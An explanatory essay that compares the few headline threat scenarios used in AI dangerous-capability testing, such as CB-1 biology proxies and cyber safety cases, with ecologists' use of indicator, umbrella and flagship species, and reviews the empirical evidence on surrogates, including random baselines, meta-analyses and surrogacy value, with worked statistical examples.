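# How well a few chosen threat scenarios stand in for the full range of AI risk

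## What it means for a few scenarios to stand in for many risks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through the production of a virus or breaking into a company's network. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release to help decide what safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Since nobody can test every way in which a general-purpose model might do damage, developers and regulators concentrate on a few threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes a path from an AI capability or behaviour to a harm, with an actor, a method and an outcome. Headline scenarios are the few that a developer or a law names for testing by default. For example, in a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, called for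 developers to test against four "Enumerated Risk" categories and publish a summary of the results.

Conservation biologists also lack the time and money to count every beetle in a forest, so they count or protect a few species in place of the rest. A surrogate is something that people measure or manage to represent something else, called the target. Ecologists have checked surrogate species against their targets for decades and have mostly found weak relationships. Their experience is relevant to AI testing because a developer who tests a model for four kinds of risk before releasing it to the public also has to form some view of the risks that nobody tested.

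*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan that present practice largely follows. ARC Evals had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread on their own, but the paper gave such tests a fixed place in decisions about training, release and security. It distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do (its propensity). It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, and describes the list as non-exhaustive. The aim was for the tests together to cover "as many plausible extreme risk threat models as possible". Practice has been narrower. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes the best-known work in this line as testing isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers designed.

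### From a scenario to a decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision that a test has to inform. The evaluators then describe the threat scenario, pick out the capability that would make the critical difference to the actor, and fix the level at which that capability counts as dangerous. In their own illustration the actor is a software developer employed at a piece of critical infrastructure, the capability is moving from one machine to another inside its network, and the threshold is code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. An evaluation suite is the set of tests that together support one such decision. (Writers in the field also use "threat model", "risk model" and "risk scenario" for what is roughly a threat scenario.)

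One example is CB-1, one of the scenarios in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on 1 September. In this scenario, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model's help to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and deploy it, which could cause catastrophic damage.

No one can run that as an experiment, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which a model can safely attempt and on which performance correlates with the capability they care about. One of Anthropic's proxies is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches 0.221, the average for human experts who took the test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer tasks, which involve planning how to acquire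 a pathogen from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade screening by DNA-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" mark requires doing so for all ten.

A higher score on such a test indicates greater danger, so a model passes by staying below the threshold. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as if it had. It added classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls, and protection against theft of the model. It released a version with the stricter safeguards to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1.

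A test score is already a stand-in for the scenario it is meant to measure, and it can be a poor one. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the scores are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work biologically. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares two other results. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Even within one scenario, writing a good protocol is different from producing a virus. The difference between that scenario and another kind of harm, such as fraud or voter manipulation,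 is presumably greater.

### From passed tests to an acceptably safe model

The argument that connects test results to a release usually stays implicit. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets it out for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. This one starts with the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, divides it into threat scenarios, derives proxy tasks and thresholds from each scenario, and ends with evaluation results. The reasoning then goes from the results back to the objective: the model failed the tasks, so it cannot give the actors in those scenarios the help they would need, so the cyber risk is acceptable. Together with similar arguments about other kinds of risk, this is meant to show that the model is acceptably safe.

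Each step up in the argument depends on a side-claim, such as that the tasks are adequate proxies or that the scenarios are the right ones. The side-claim at the top is that the breakdown into kinds of risk is adequate. This means that the developer has identified all the major kinds, and that several individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues placed this claim outside the scope of their template and expected developers to support it mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. They thought that uncertainty about completeness was "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, has a premise of the same kind. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

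Developers have become more careful about what they conclude from test results. Anthropic used to sort its tests by whether they could "rule out" a dangerous capability. Its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, replaced those terms with overall judgements of risk and described the biological evaluations as "bounded measurements". Mythos Preview had already saturated many of the company's most objectively scored tests. The change is honest, but it makes a pass harder to define. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the November model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

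### Three claims and their ecological names

Someone who concludes that a model is acceptably safe because it passed a set of tests may be relying on any of three claims about the risks those tests don't cover. Each claim has a counterpart in *On the Use of Surrogate Species in Conservation Biology* (Caro and O'Doherty, 1999), which criticizes conservation biologists for using the terms for different surrogates interchangeably.

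The indicator claim is that the tested risks predict the untested ones. In biology, an indicator species is a species or group whose presence or diversity is used to infer that of others. Caro and O'Doherty distinguish indicators of environmental health (such as pelicans, which accumulate DDT), of population trends in other species, and of biodiversity. Biodiversity indicators are the closest to AI testing. For example, the number of tiger beetle species in a region predicts the number of bird and butterfly species at very large scales. A variant, the higher-taxon approach, estimates the number of species in a place from the number of genera or families, which are quicker to count.

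Goemans and colleagues use a few cyberattack scenarios as an indicator for the rest. They advise developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which demand the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a high concern in other cyberattack scenarios. This reasoning is plausible when harms lie along a single scale of difficulty. It is less plausible across fields because, as CSIS points out, models do not become more dangerous evenly as they improve. The direct way to check whether a suite of scenarios indicates other risks is to leave one risk out when choosing the suite, measure that risk afterwards in many models, and see whether the suite's results predicted it.

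Conservationists who protect an umbrella species assume that this will also protect other species that share its habitat. Planners used the yearly range of migrating wildebeest to draw the boundaries of the Serengeti and Ngorongoro protected areas in Tanzania. But a large range is not enough to make a species a good umbrella. Black rhinoceroses in Namibia's Kaokoveld region have large ranges, but their ranges don't shift with the seasons as other plant-eaters' ranges do, so a reserve drawn around the rhinos could miss the other animals. In 1999 Caro and O'Doherty knew of no study that made a strong empirical case for any umbrella species, although many conservation plans relied on the idea.

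For AI, the umbrella claim would be that safeguards built for the tested risks also protect against the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) comes close to this claim when it says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. That may mean only that these two risks were the obstacles to release. Whether the safeguards cover other risks depends on how they work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% and still barred dual-use work in virology and toxicology. This precision helps biologists, but a classifier that precise will stop few harms it wasn't built to stop. Protection against model theft is a better candidate for an umbrella safeguard, because it prevents every misuse a thief could make of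 the model.

The flagship claim is the most modest. A flagship species is one that conservationists choose for its public appeal, to raise support and money. The giant panda can do this for the World Wide Fund for Nature even if its condition doesn't predict that of other species and protecting it doesn't protect them. In the same way, a vivid test about bioweapons might persuade a legislature to fund AI safety in general. Shevlane and colleagues similarly suggested engaging demonstrations of worrying capabilities for policymakers and the public. Such a test can succeed in raising support without giving any information about an untested risk.

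Evidence that a surrogate works for one purpose does not show that it works for another. Caro and O'Doherty compared five classes of surrogate species (three kinds of indicator, plus umbrellas and flagships) on 18 selection criteria and found no criterion on which all five agreed. Managers had used the common loon, a diving bird, as an indicator of both habitat quality and other species' populations. It was a poor indicator of both because it migrates, responds variably to its environment and breeds slowly, though it might make a good flagship for lakes. Some species can serve several purposes. The spotted owl was a good umbrella for old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest and a flagship in the dispute over logging there, though its value as an indicator of other populations was more doubtful. Caro and O'Doherty advised stating the goal first, choosing the surrogate by explicit criteria,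 and running a pilot study before relying on it.

### How to measure whether one test predicts another

The indicator claim is statistical, and the invented scores below show what the usual figures mean. Five models take a virology test and a fraud-planning test, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Virology score | Fraud score | Virology rank (1 = lowest) | Fraud rank (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
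| A | 10 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 72 | 5 | 5 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise exactly together). To calculate it, we multiply each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance from the average on the other, then add up the products. We divide that total by the square root of the product of the two tests' sums of squared distances. Here the averages are 30 and 28, the products add up to 1,000, and the squared distances add up to 1,000 and 2,440, so the correlation is 1,000 / √(1,000 × 2,440), or 0.64.

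The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. Here that square is 0.41, so virology scores account for 41% of the variation in fraud scores. A correlation of 0.3 would explain only 9%.

Rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, and here it is exactly 0. The apparent relationship comes entirely from model E, which scores far higher on fraud than the others. Among the other four, fraud scores fall as virology scores rise, so a developer who cleared model A because of its low virology score would have cleared the model with the second-highest fraud score of the five.

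Even a perfect correlation between two tests would not show whether a model is safe, because the tests could rank every model identically while all the models fell below the danger threshold on one and above it on the other. When people use a surrogate to make a choice, such as which land to protect, its surrogacy value measures its usefulness more directly than correlation does. This value is how much the guided choice improves on a random one, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is the best possible choice.

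### The view that headline scenarios are worst cases

A defender of current practice can reject the comparison with surrogate species by arguing that developers test for bioweapons and major cyberattacks because those are the worst things a model might enable, not because they represent other risks. The founding paper, by Shevlane and colleagues, supports this reading. It covers only extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. It leaves out structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. It also leaves out harm from models that do important jobs incompetently, because other tests for this existed. OpenAI also includes severity among its published criteria for choosing risks. Focusing on the worst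 harms is sensible because testing time is scarce and society can often correct a smaller harm after it appears, which may not be true of a pandemic.

The worst-case view does not require risks to be correlated, but it does require the list to include the worst cases. Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threat models and too much trust in the results among the limitations of evaluation. Under this view, a developer whose model passes may conclude only that it will not enable these particular catastrophes, not that it is acceptably safe.

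How severe a harm would be is also a separate matter from how hard it is to cause. CSIS pictures each harm as a gate that an actor reaches by ladder, with AI supplying some of the rungs, and stresses that the gate's height represents only the difficulty of causing the harm. A nuclear weapon is behind a very high gate, because an AI model cannot supply enriched uranium. A model that is no use to someone seeking a nuclear weapon may still be more than enough for someone attempting a lesser crime. Goemans and colleagues propose that if a model fails at the tested scenarios, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That inference depends on testing the easiest scenarios, which a suite of worst cases may not include.

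## Umbrella and flagship species tested against species picked at random

Caro and O'Doherty noted in 1999 that there was no strong empirical case for umbrella species. A year later, *Umbrellas and flagships* (Andelman and Fagan, 2000) compared several popular ways of choosing surrogate species with choosing species at random. None did significantly better than random choice.

The researchers used three databases of where species of concern occur. The smallest covered the coastal sage scrub of southern California, and the next covered the Columbia Plateau, a dry region in the interior of the Pacific Northwest. The third covered the continental United States, with records by county. The range of scales matters because a surrogate that works at one scale can fail at another.

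The surrogate schemes were rules for picking species from these databases, and they included flagship, umbrella and biodiversity-indicator types. One rule was to pick big carnivores, another to pick wide-ranging species, both of them typical umbrellas. A third rule picked charismatic species, the usual flagships. A fourth picked keystone species, which affect their communities far more than their numbers would suggest. (Sea otters are the standard example, because they eat the urchins that would otherwise strip a kelp forest.)

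### From a list of species to a set of reserves

A list of surrogates helps protect species only once someone uses it to choose land. Arthur et al., in a paper on probabilistic reserve site selection, describe the approach that conservation researchers have applied most often, which is to pick sites that cover as many species as possible. In the simplest version, a species is covered if it occurs in at least one of the chosen sites. A planner who relies on surrogates picks sites that cover them and hopes the same sites will cover the other species.

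Andelman and Fagan asked how many species each scheme would potentially protect, and at what cost. Neither figure means much alone, because a planner could cover every species in a region by buying all of it, or spend very little by buying a single cheap site.

This tests the choice of land rather than how well the number of species in one group predicts the number in another. Land chosen for its carnivores may contain most of the plants even if the number of carnivores in a place is a poor guide to the number of plants there. A respectable correlation between the two numbers doesn't help if the chosen land misses the plants that live nowhere else.

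### What a random set of species would have covered

An invented example shows why the comparison with random species was needed. A region has 40 sites and 100 species of concern. A conservation group picks five charismatic species and finds four sites that together contain all five. Those four sites contain 60 of the 100 species, so the group can truthfully report that protecting five popular animals also protects 55 other species on a tenth of the land.

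Suppose we draw five species at random from the same list of 100, find four sites that contain them, and count the species covered. We repeat this 1,000 times, and the random sets cover 58 species on average. Choosing charismatic animals has then gained the group two species, not 55.

An average as high as 58 doesn't require any ecological connection between the species. Suppose that 72 of the 100 species are widespread and occur in ten sites each, while 28 are restricted to two sites each. Once we set aside the five random surrogates, about 68 widespread and 27 restricted species remain. If the planner picks four sites without regard to a particular widespread species, the chance that all four miss it is

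(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) = 0.30.

So the four sites will contain about 70% of the widespread species, or 48 of them, by chance. By the same calculation, each restricted species has a 19% chance of being in the chosen sites, which adds another five species. With the five surrogates, the total is 58.

Random sets vary, so comparing 60 with their average is not enough to show whether it is a good result. If the species in this example are scattered independently of one another, about a third of random sets will cover 60 species or more, and only about 4% will cover 66 or more. By the usual standard, a set is significantly better than random if fewer than 5% of random sets do as well, so the charismatic set would have to cover at least 66 species.

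A statistically significant gain can also be too small to be useful. If the random sets had all covered between 57 and 59 species, a score of 60 would have beaten every one of them, but it would have been only two species above their average of 58. Surrogacy value measures the size of the gain as a share of the gap between the random average and the best possible score. If the best choice of four sites would cover 80 species, that gap is 22 species, and the charismatic set's gain of 2 gives it a surrogacy value of 0.09.

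The random sets must also contain as many species as the set they are compared with. Protecting ten species usually takes more sites than protecting five, and more sites contain more species of every kind, so a comparison of ten umbrella species with five random ones would mostly reflect the difference in number.

The later paper *Improving the surrogacy effectiveness of charismatic megafauna* examined Africa's "Big Five" (lion, leopard, elephant, rhinoceros and buffalo), using data on more than 600 species and other biodiversity features in a hotspot in south-eastern Africa. It reports that adding birds, amphibians, reptiles and habitat types to the Big Five made the set better at representing poorly surveyed plants and invertebrates. That is useful advice for anyone who has the extra records. But any longer list would probably help somewhat, so a comparison with a random list of the same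 length is needed to find out how much of the gain came from choosing those groups.

The comparison also has to account for the number of sites each set needs. If the charismatic animals lived far apart and needed six sites, while a typical random set needed four, then covering 60 species would be a worse result than the random set's, even though the random set covered slightly fewer species.

Claims about AI tests need a random baseline too. If a developer found that its four headline scenarios gave warning of 60% of other risks, that would be weak evidence that the four were well chosen until someone had compared them with sets drawn at random from a longer list.

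### No scheme beat the random sets

Andelman and Fagan found that none of the schemes performed significantly better than a comparable number of species picked at random, whether in the sage scrub, on the Columbia Plateau or across the continental United States. They concluded that the usefulness of umbrella and flagship species as surrogates for regional biodiversity "may be limited", a cautious conclusion given these results. They accepted that some of the species may have considerable publicity value. The flagship claim requires only that, so the study is evidence against the umbrella claim but not the flagship claim.

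People had picked the surrogate species for their size, popular appeal and large range, but these traits gave no detectable advantage over picking species at random. Reserves designed for big carnivores may still protect a great many species.

Planners who choose five species at random still need to know where those five live, and this information is useful when threatened species are clustered. An Oregon State University description of work by the economists Stephen Polasky and Amy Ando with two colleagues cites an earlier study in *Science*, which found that a relatively small number of US counties contain a large number of endangered species. When species are clustered like this, many different lists of endangered species will lead a planner to some of the same counties.

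A large range may even be a drawback in a test of this sort. If a wolf occurs in 30 sites out of 40, a planner can meet its requirement almost anywhere, so including it barely narrows the choice of sites. A plant that grows in only two sites narrows the choice much more, and random draws from a list of species of concern will often include a few such plants. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why a large range, which makes an animal look like a good umbrella, did not help.

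Umbrella species can look better when the baseline is proportional representation rather than species picked at random. Thorne, Cameron and Quinn (2006), in *A Conservation Design for the Central Coast of California*, designed a reserve network around mountain lion habitat and checked whether it represented other elements of biodiversity in proportion. Most were represented more than proportionally, but amphibians, reptiles and mammals found only in that area did worse.

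A proportional share is roughly what land chosen at random would contain, so the mountain lion network beat random land for most of what Thorne and colleagues examined. Andelman and Fagan compared surrogates with random species. The two results are compatible, because reserves planned around random species may well beat random land too. Random land is the right baseline if the planner would otherwise buy whatever land comes up for sale, and random species are the right baseline if the planner would otherwise plan around another species. The comparison with random species is the one that bears on whether mountain lions were a good choice of surrogate.

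A scheme that is "not significantly better" than random may still have a modest advantage. In the invented example, a charismatic set that covered 63 species would beat the random average by five and still fail the test, because about one random set in seven does as well. Small random sets vary more, so a modest advantage is even harder to detect in schemes with few members, such as those built on big carnivores, since no region has many species of them. But three failures at three different scales make a large advantage unlikely. They also fit the later literature, in which indicator species have mostly shown weak correlations with other species, according to a summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, SLU (2023).

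The paper became a standard citation against surrogates. Wiens et al. (2008), who worked on the Columbia Basin, list it among the sources of "substantial criticism" of the approach. They still saw a use for surrogates and tried to work out where they would perform best.

### County records, unmapped species and survival

County records show only roughly where a species lives. San Bernardino County in California covers about 20,000 square miles of mountains, desert and suburbs, so two species can both be on its list without sharing a habitat. If a planner chooses a county because a species is recorded there, an actual reserve in that county may still miss the species. This inflates the count of covered species for surrogates and random sets alike, so it doesn't obviously favour either. But it also blurs real differences between them. If large carnivores do share their patches of forest with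 an unusual number of other species, county records would hide much of that, and the surrogates would look more like random species than they are. The national result is most exposed to this problem. The two regional databases gave the same result, which suggests that county records are not the whole explanation.

Another limit, harder to get around, is that Andelman and Fagan could count only species whose locations someone had recorded. Planners want surrogates because they don't know where most species live. The recorded species were all species of concern, which people had already noticed and looked for. No database of recorded species can directly show whether big carnivores cover unrecorded beetles and fungi any better than random species do. Similarly, an AI developer can check its suite only against risks that someone has found a way to measure.

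The study also measured whether species were present, not whether they would survive. Caro's later critique, *Umbrella species*, separates two uses of the term. Some planners use an umbrella species to find areas rich in species across a large region. Others use one to make a local reserve big enough to hold populations of the species that live alongside it. Andelman and Fagan's comparison mainly tests the first use. It can't show whether a reserve large enough for grizzly bears also helps smaller animals survive droughts and disease, because in records of presence a species with ten individuals left counts the same as one with ten thousand.

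There is some evidence that umbrella species do better when researchers look at abundance. *Single species conservation as an umbrella for management of landscape threats*, a study of North American sagebrush country, used maps that showed where most species occur but not how abundant they are. In defence of those maps, it cites a global meta-analysis by Branton and Richardson, who found that other species were more abundant where umbrella species were present. This is limited support for umbrellas because the meta-analysis compared places with and without the umbrella species, and good habitat could make both that species and its neighbours abundant without a conservation plan. The comparison also doesn't show whether places chosen for a random species would have had just as many animals.

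A species that lives inside the reserve may still need something the umbrella species does not. For example, a fence that keeps out poachers will not remove an invasive weed. Ward, Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Use of surrogate species to cost‐effectively prioritize conservation actions*, therefore considered threats and the cost of managing them, as well as overlapping ranges, when choosing surrogates.

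## What 34 reviews of surrogate species found, and how the choice of test changes the result

Andelman and Fagan tested a few selection rules in one country. Tälle, Ranius and Öckinger (2023) covered wider evidence in *The usefulness of surrogates in biodiversity conservation* by examining the reviews ecologists had written by January 2022. They searched four databases and kept the 34 reviews that used empirical evidence, dealt with species on land, and looked at conditions at one time rather than trends. Thirteen were meta-analyses, each of which pooled the numerical results of between 14 and 400 studies. The other 21 summarized the literature without pooling results.

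| Type of surrogate | Reviews | Of which meta-analyses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator species | 17 | 9 | Diversity of the surrogate group explains 13% of the variation in other groups (averages from 11% to 26%) |
| Higher taxa | 4 | 2 | Diversity of genera, families and so on explains 70% of the variation in lower levels (56% and 84%) |
| Umbrella species | 10 | 3 | Mixed |
| Keystone species | 5 | 0 | No review tested whether conserving them benefits other species |
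| Flagship species | 2 | 0 | Reviews covered publicity and fundraising, not the benefit to other species |

Some reviews covered several types of surrogate. A few discussed surrogates in general and concluded that it is hard to predict when the approach will work.

The last two rows reflect a lack of tests rather than bad results. Reviewers had argued that beavers, prairie dogs and dung beetles are keystone species, but one review in the set found that about 75% of studies that call a species a keystone offer no empirical support. A few studies of flagship species found that money raised for one species also helped others, but no review had pooled them. Tälle and colleagues also left out trends, so their results don't show whether a surrogate that matches other species today would give warning when those species decline.

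### How much one group of species reveals about another

The 13% figure comes from eight meta-analyses, each of which compared the number or diversity of species in one group with that in another across many places. The number of plant species explained 26% of the variation in plant-eating insects, 20% of the variation in animals generally, and 11% of the variation in soil microbes. Birds explained 18% of the variation in other groups. Tälle and colleagues gave more weight to the meta-analyses with more correlations. A simple average would be 16%. The eight meta-analyses are probably not independent, because they draw on much the same literature.

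The averages range from 11% to 26%, but individual pairs of groups vary far more. Westgate, Barton and colleagues (2014), in *Global meta-analysis reveals low consistency of biodiversity congruence relationships*, collected 742 correlations between the number of species in one group and the number in another. The mean correlation was 0.35, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.36. About one correlation in six was zero or negative.

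Tälle and colleagues list this study at 12%, which is the square of the mean correlation. Squaring each correlation first and then averaging would give about 25%, because strong negative correlations also explain variance. (The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, here 0.12 + 0.13.) So the average is low partly because relationships are strong in some places and absent or reversed in others, although some of the spread must be noise from small studies. This doesn't help a planner much without knowing in advance which pairs are strong. Westgate and colleagues tried to predict that from the size of the study region, latitude, elevation and how closely related the two groups were, but about 85% of the variation remained unexplained.

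A figure of 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, the square root of 0.13. Suppose the forests in a region have 100 beetle species on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A guess of 100 for any one forest is then typically off by about 20. If a forest's plant richness is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for its number of beetle species rises by 0.36 × 20, to about 107. The typical error falls from 20 to 20 × √(1 − 0.13), or about 18.7.

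The same correlation looks a little more useful for sorting forests into better and worse. If both counts follow a bell curve, about 62% of the forests with above-average plant counts will also have above-average beetle counts, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A planner who protected the richest tenth of forests for plants would miss about three-quarters of the richest tenth for beetles, compared with 90% if the two were unrelated.

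Tälle and colleagues give several reasons for weak relationships between surrogates and the species they represent. Two species with identical needs would compete, so species that live together tend to share only some of their requirements. Diseases and chance events also affect them differently. Finally, ecologists prefer surrogates that are unlikely to die out locally, because a surrogate that disappears is no longer useful. But a hardy species is a poor guide to the fragile ones that conservationists worry about most.

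### Why counts of genera and families do better

The 70% for higher taxa corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. In the beetle example, knowing the number of genera would cut the typical error from 20 species to 11. Tälle and colleagues think the relationship is strong because closely related species share many ecological traits and so respond to their surroundings in similar ways.

Arithmetic probably contributes too, because a surveyor records a genus only by finding at least one of its species, which makes the surrogate partly a count of the target. Suppose every genus has two species, and each species has a 30% chance of occurring at any site, independently of the others. Knowing whether one species is present then doesn't help predict whether another is. But for each genus, the number of species present has a variance of 0.42, the presence of the genus has a variance of 0.25, and their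 covariance is 0.294. The number of genera at a site would therefore explain 0.294² / (0.42 × 0.25), or 82%, of the variation in the number of species. Under the same assumptions, the number of species in one group would explain none of the variation in the number of species in a separate group.

The higher-taxon approach is still useful. Someone who can identify beetles only to genus can use it to get a good estimate of how many beetle species a forest has, with little effort. But because the method uses beetles to estimate beetles, it gives no reason to think that beetle genera predict the number of frog species. Westgate and colleagues left comparisons within a single group out of their study of relationships between groups. An AI developer would see a similar effect if it compared a model's virology score with a total biology score that included the virology questions.

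The figure of 70% is also less secure than the 13%, because it is the midpoint of only two meta-analyses. One found 84% using the number of taxa, and the other found 56% using a diversity index that also accounts for how evenly individuals are spread among taxa. The correlation weakens as the categories get broader, from genus to family to order, though counting families takes less work than counting genera. Neeson (2013) describes the performance of higher taxa across field studies as "markedly inconsistent", with no agreement on whether to count genera or families. It uses a mathematical model to show how the results depend on the diversity of the region, the structure of the community and the amount of sampling. Two of the older reviews in Tälle and colleagues' set warn against using higher taxa where biologists defined them by tradition rather than by evolutionary descent.

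### When surrogates work better

Surrogates tend to do better when they are ecologically similar to their targets. Three meta-analyses found stronger correlations between groups that were closely related, such as two groups of plants rather than plants and animals, or that had similar traits, such as mobility and range size. Westgate and colleagues found no effect of relatedness, but they compared only broad groups, such as beetles with birds. Ecological connection may matter more than kinship, since plants and the insects that eat them are very distantly related but had the highest average of the eight pairs.

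Six of the seven meta-analyses that examined the size of the study region also found stronger correlations in larger regions, and all three that examined the size of each sampled plot found stronger correlations with larger plots. One explanation is that a few factors, such as climate, determine how many species of any kind live in a large area, while in a small area different species respond to different local factors.

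Conservationists seldom make decisions at the scale of a continent, so Tälle and colleagues recommend surrogates for regions and landscapes rather than for local sites. Westgate and colleagues' results cast doubt on that advice when the surrogate is a count of species. In their data, agreement between species counts was lowest at middle scales, and 40% of the correlations came from regions of 1,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, where agreement was generally low. However, agreement about which species occur where rose steadily with the size of the region.

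Tälle and colleagues' third condition is using several groups together, since different groups need different habitats and are sensitive to different disturbances. A combination of birds, mammals and vascular plants represented other species better than any one of them did. *Optimal taxonomic groups for biodiversity assessment* compares 12 groups to find the set whose members best complement one another. When the data were combined in simple ways, no single group was the best surrogate for both the number and the mix of species in a place. However, a set costs more to survey, and as with the additions to the Big Five, some of its advantage may come simply from including more species.

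The reviews did not support several other plausible rules. One meta-analysis found stronger correlations in the tropics, while another found them at higher latitudes. The best surrogate group differed from review to review. There was also no clear evidence that surrogates chosen by experts had stronger relationships with other species than surrogates chosen at random, which is consistent with Andelman and Fagan's findings. Tälle and colleagues conclude that a surrogate that works in one place may not work in another, so ecologists will probably have to repeat the selection each time. Having to repeat it would reduce the amount of work that surrogates save.

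### How far a surrogate improves on random choice

The results of the three meta-analyses of umbrella species differ partly because they made different comparisons. Branton and Richardson compared sites with and without an umbrella species and found about six more species, on average, where the umbrella lived, but this comparison can't rule out the effect of good habitat. They also found that small animals made better umbrellas than large ones, although large ones are usually preferred. A second meta-analysis tested whether sites chosen for one group would serve another. Picking the sites richest in the first group worked in 25% of tests. Complementarity, which means choosing each new site for what it adds to those already chosen, worked in 50%. Rodrigues and Brooks (2007) measured surrogacy value and got the least favourable result.

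To calculate surrogacy value, researchers draw three species accumulation curves. Each shows how many target species a set of reserves covers as a planner adds sites. For the surrogate curve, the planner picks sites for the surrogate and counts the target species that happen to live there. For the optimal curve, the planner picks sites with full knowledge of the target species. The random curve is an average over many random sequences of sites; *A global reptile assessment highlights shared conservation needs of tetrapods*, for instance, uses 100 of them. If S, O and R are the areas under the surrogate, optimal and random curves, then

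surrogacy value = (S − R) / (O − R).

A value of 1 is the best possible result, 0 is the same as random choice, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than random choice. Here are three invented curves for a planner who can afford three sites.

| Sites chosen | Species covered, random (R) | Species covered, surrogate (S) | Species covered, optimal (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
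| 2 | 35 | 38 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 75 |
| Total | 105 | 115 | 175 |

The sum of each column approximates the area under its curve, and these sums give (115 − 105) / (175 − 105), or 0.14. Some researchers use only the final row, which here gives (53 − 50) / (75 − 50), or 0.12.

The median value that Rodrigues and Brooks obtained is also 0.12, from 464 tests in 16 studies, according to Sayer, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction*. Tälle and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.28. A value of 0.12 means that the surrogate achieved 12% of the possible improvement over random selection. In the invented example, the surrogate gains the planner three of the 25 species that full knowledge would have gained, so the planner covers only 6% more species than by choosing at random. Albuquerque and Beier (2016), in *Predicted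 rarity‐weighted richness, a new tool to prioritize sites for species representation*, incorrectly describe 0.12 as a 12% improvement on random selection. They also report from the same review that surrogates beat random choice of sites in 59% of cases.

The surrogacy value can change a lot depending on how much improvement is possible. If the best three sites covered 55 species instead of 75, the same gain of three species would give a value of 3/5, or 0.60. A high value can therefore mean that the surrogate worked well or that there was little to gain from better information.

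A surrogate with a value near zero, which only matches random choice, can also still be useful. As Albuquerque and Beier explain, random sites give a fairly unbiased sample of a region's species. Real reserves often do not, because governments tend to put them on infertile land that nobody else wants. A planner who would otherwise accept such land might gain a lot from using the surrogate.

Albuquerque and Beier also tested a way to rely less on surrogates. They took species surveys from a random 10% of sites, used climate, vegetation and terrain to predict which other sites would have many narrowly distributed species, and ranked all the sites by that prediction. Across six sets of bird and plant data, the median surrogacy value was 0.39 with surveys of 10% of sites and 0.56 with surveys of 20%. These figures are not strictly comparable with 0.12, because the surveys covered the same group,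 birds or plants, that the planner wanted to protect. But they suggest that surveying a sample of that group can guide the choice of sites better than complete data on a surrogate.

### Newer and higher values

Pooled surrogacy values depend on which studies are included. Westgate and colleagues found only six articles that used this index to compare one group of species with another. The 104 values in those articles had a mean of 0.36, three times the median from 2007.

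Unlike a correlation, a surrogacy value also depends on which group serves as the surrogate. In the most extreme case that Westgate and colleagues found, swapping the roles of mammals and dragonflies changed the value from 0.57 to −0.44. If random selection covered 50 species and the best possible selection covered 75, the surrogate would cover 64 species at the first value and 39 at the second. Swapping roles changed the value by 0.20 on average.

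Sayer and colleagues obtained some of the highest recent surrogacy values, in a single global study rather than a meta-analysis. They tested whether threatened mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, most of which live on land, were good surrogates for threatened freshwater fishes, crustaceans and dragonflies. When the researchers favoured places with many narrowly distributed species, the four groups together had a surrogacy value of 0.66. When they favoured the places most important to the species with the smallest ranges, the value fell to 0.58. For amphibians alone, it fell from 0.45 to 0.21, or from "reasonable" to nearly the bottom of "poor" by the researchers' own labels. The animals, the targets and the index were the same in both tests.

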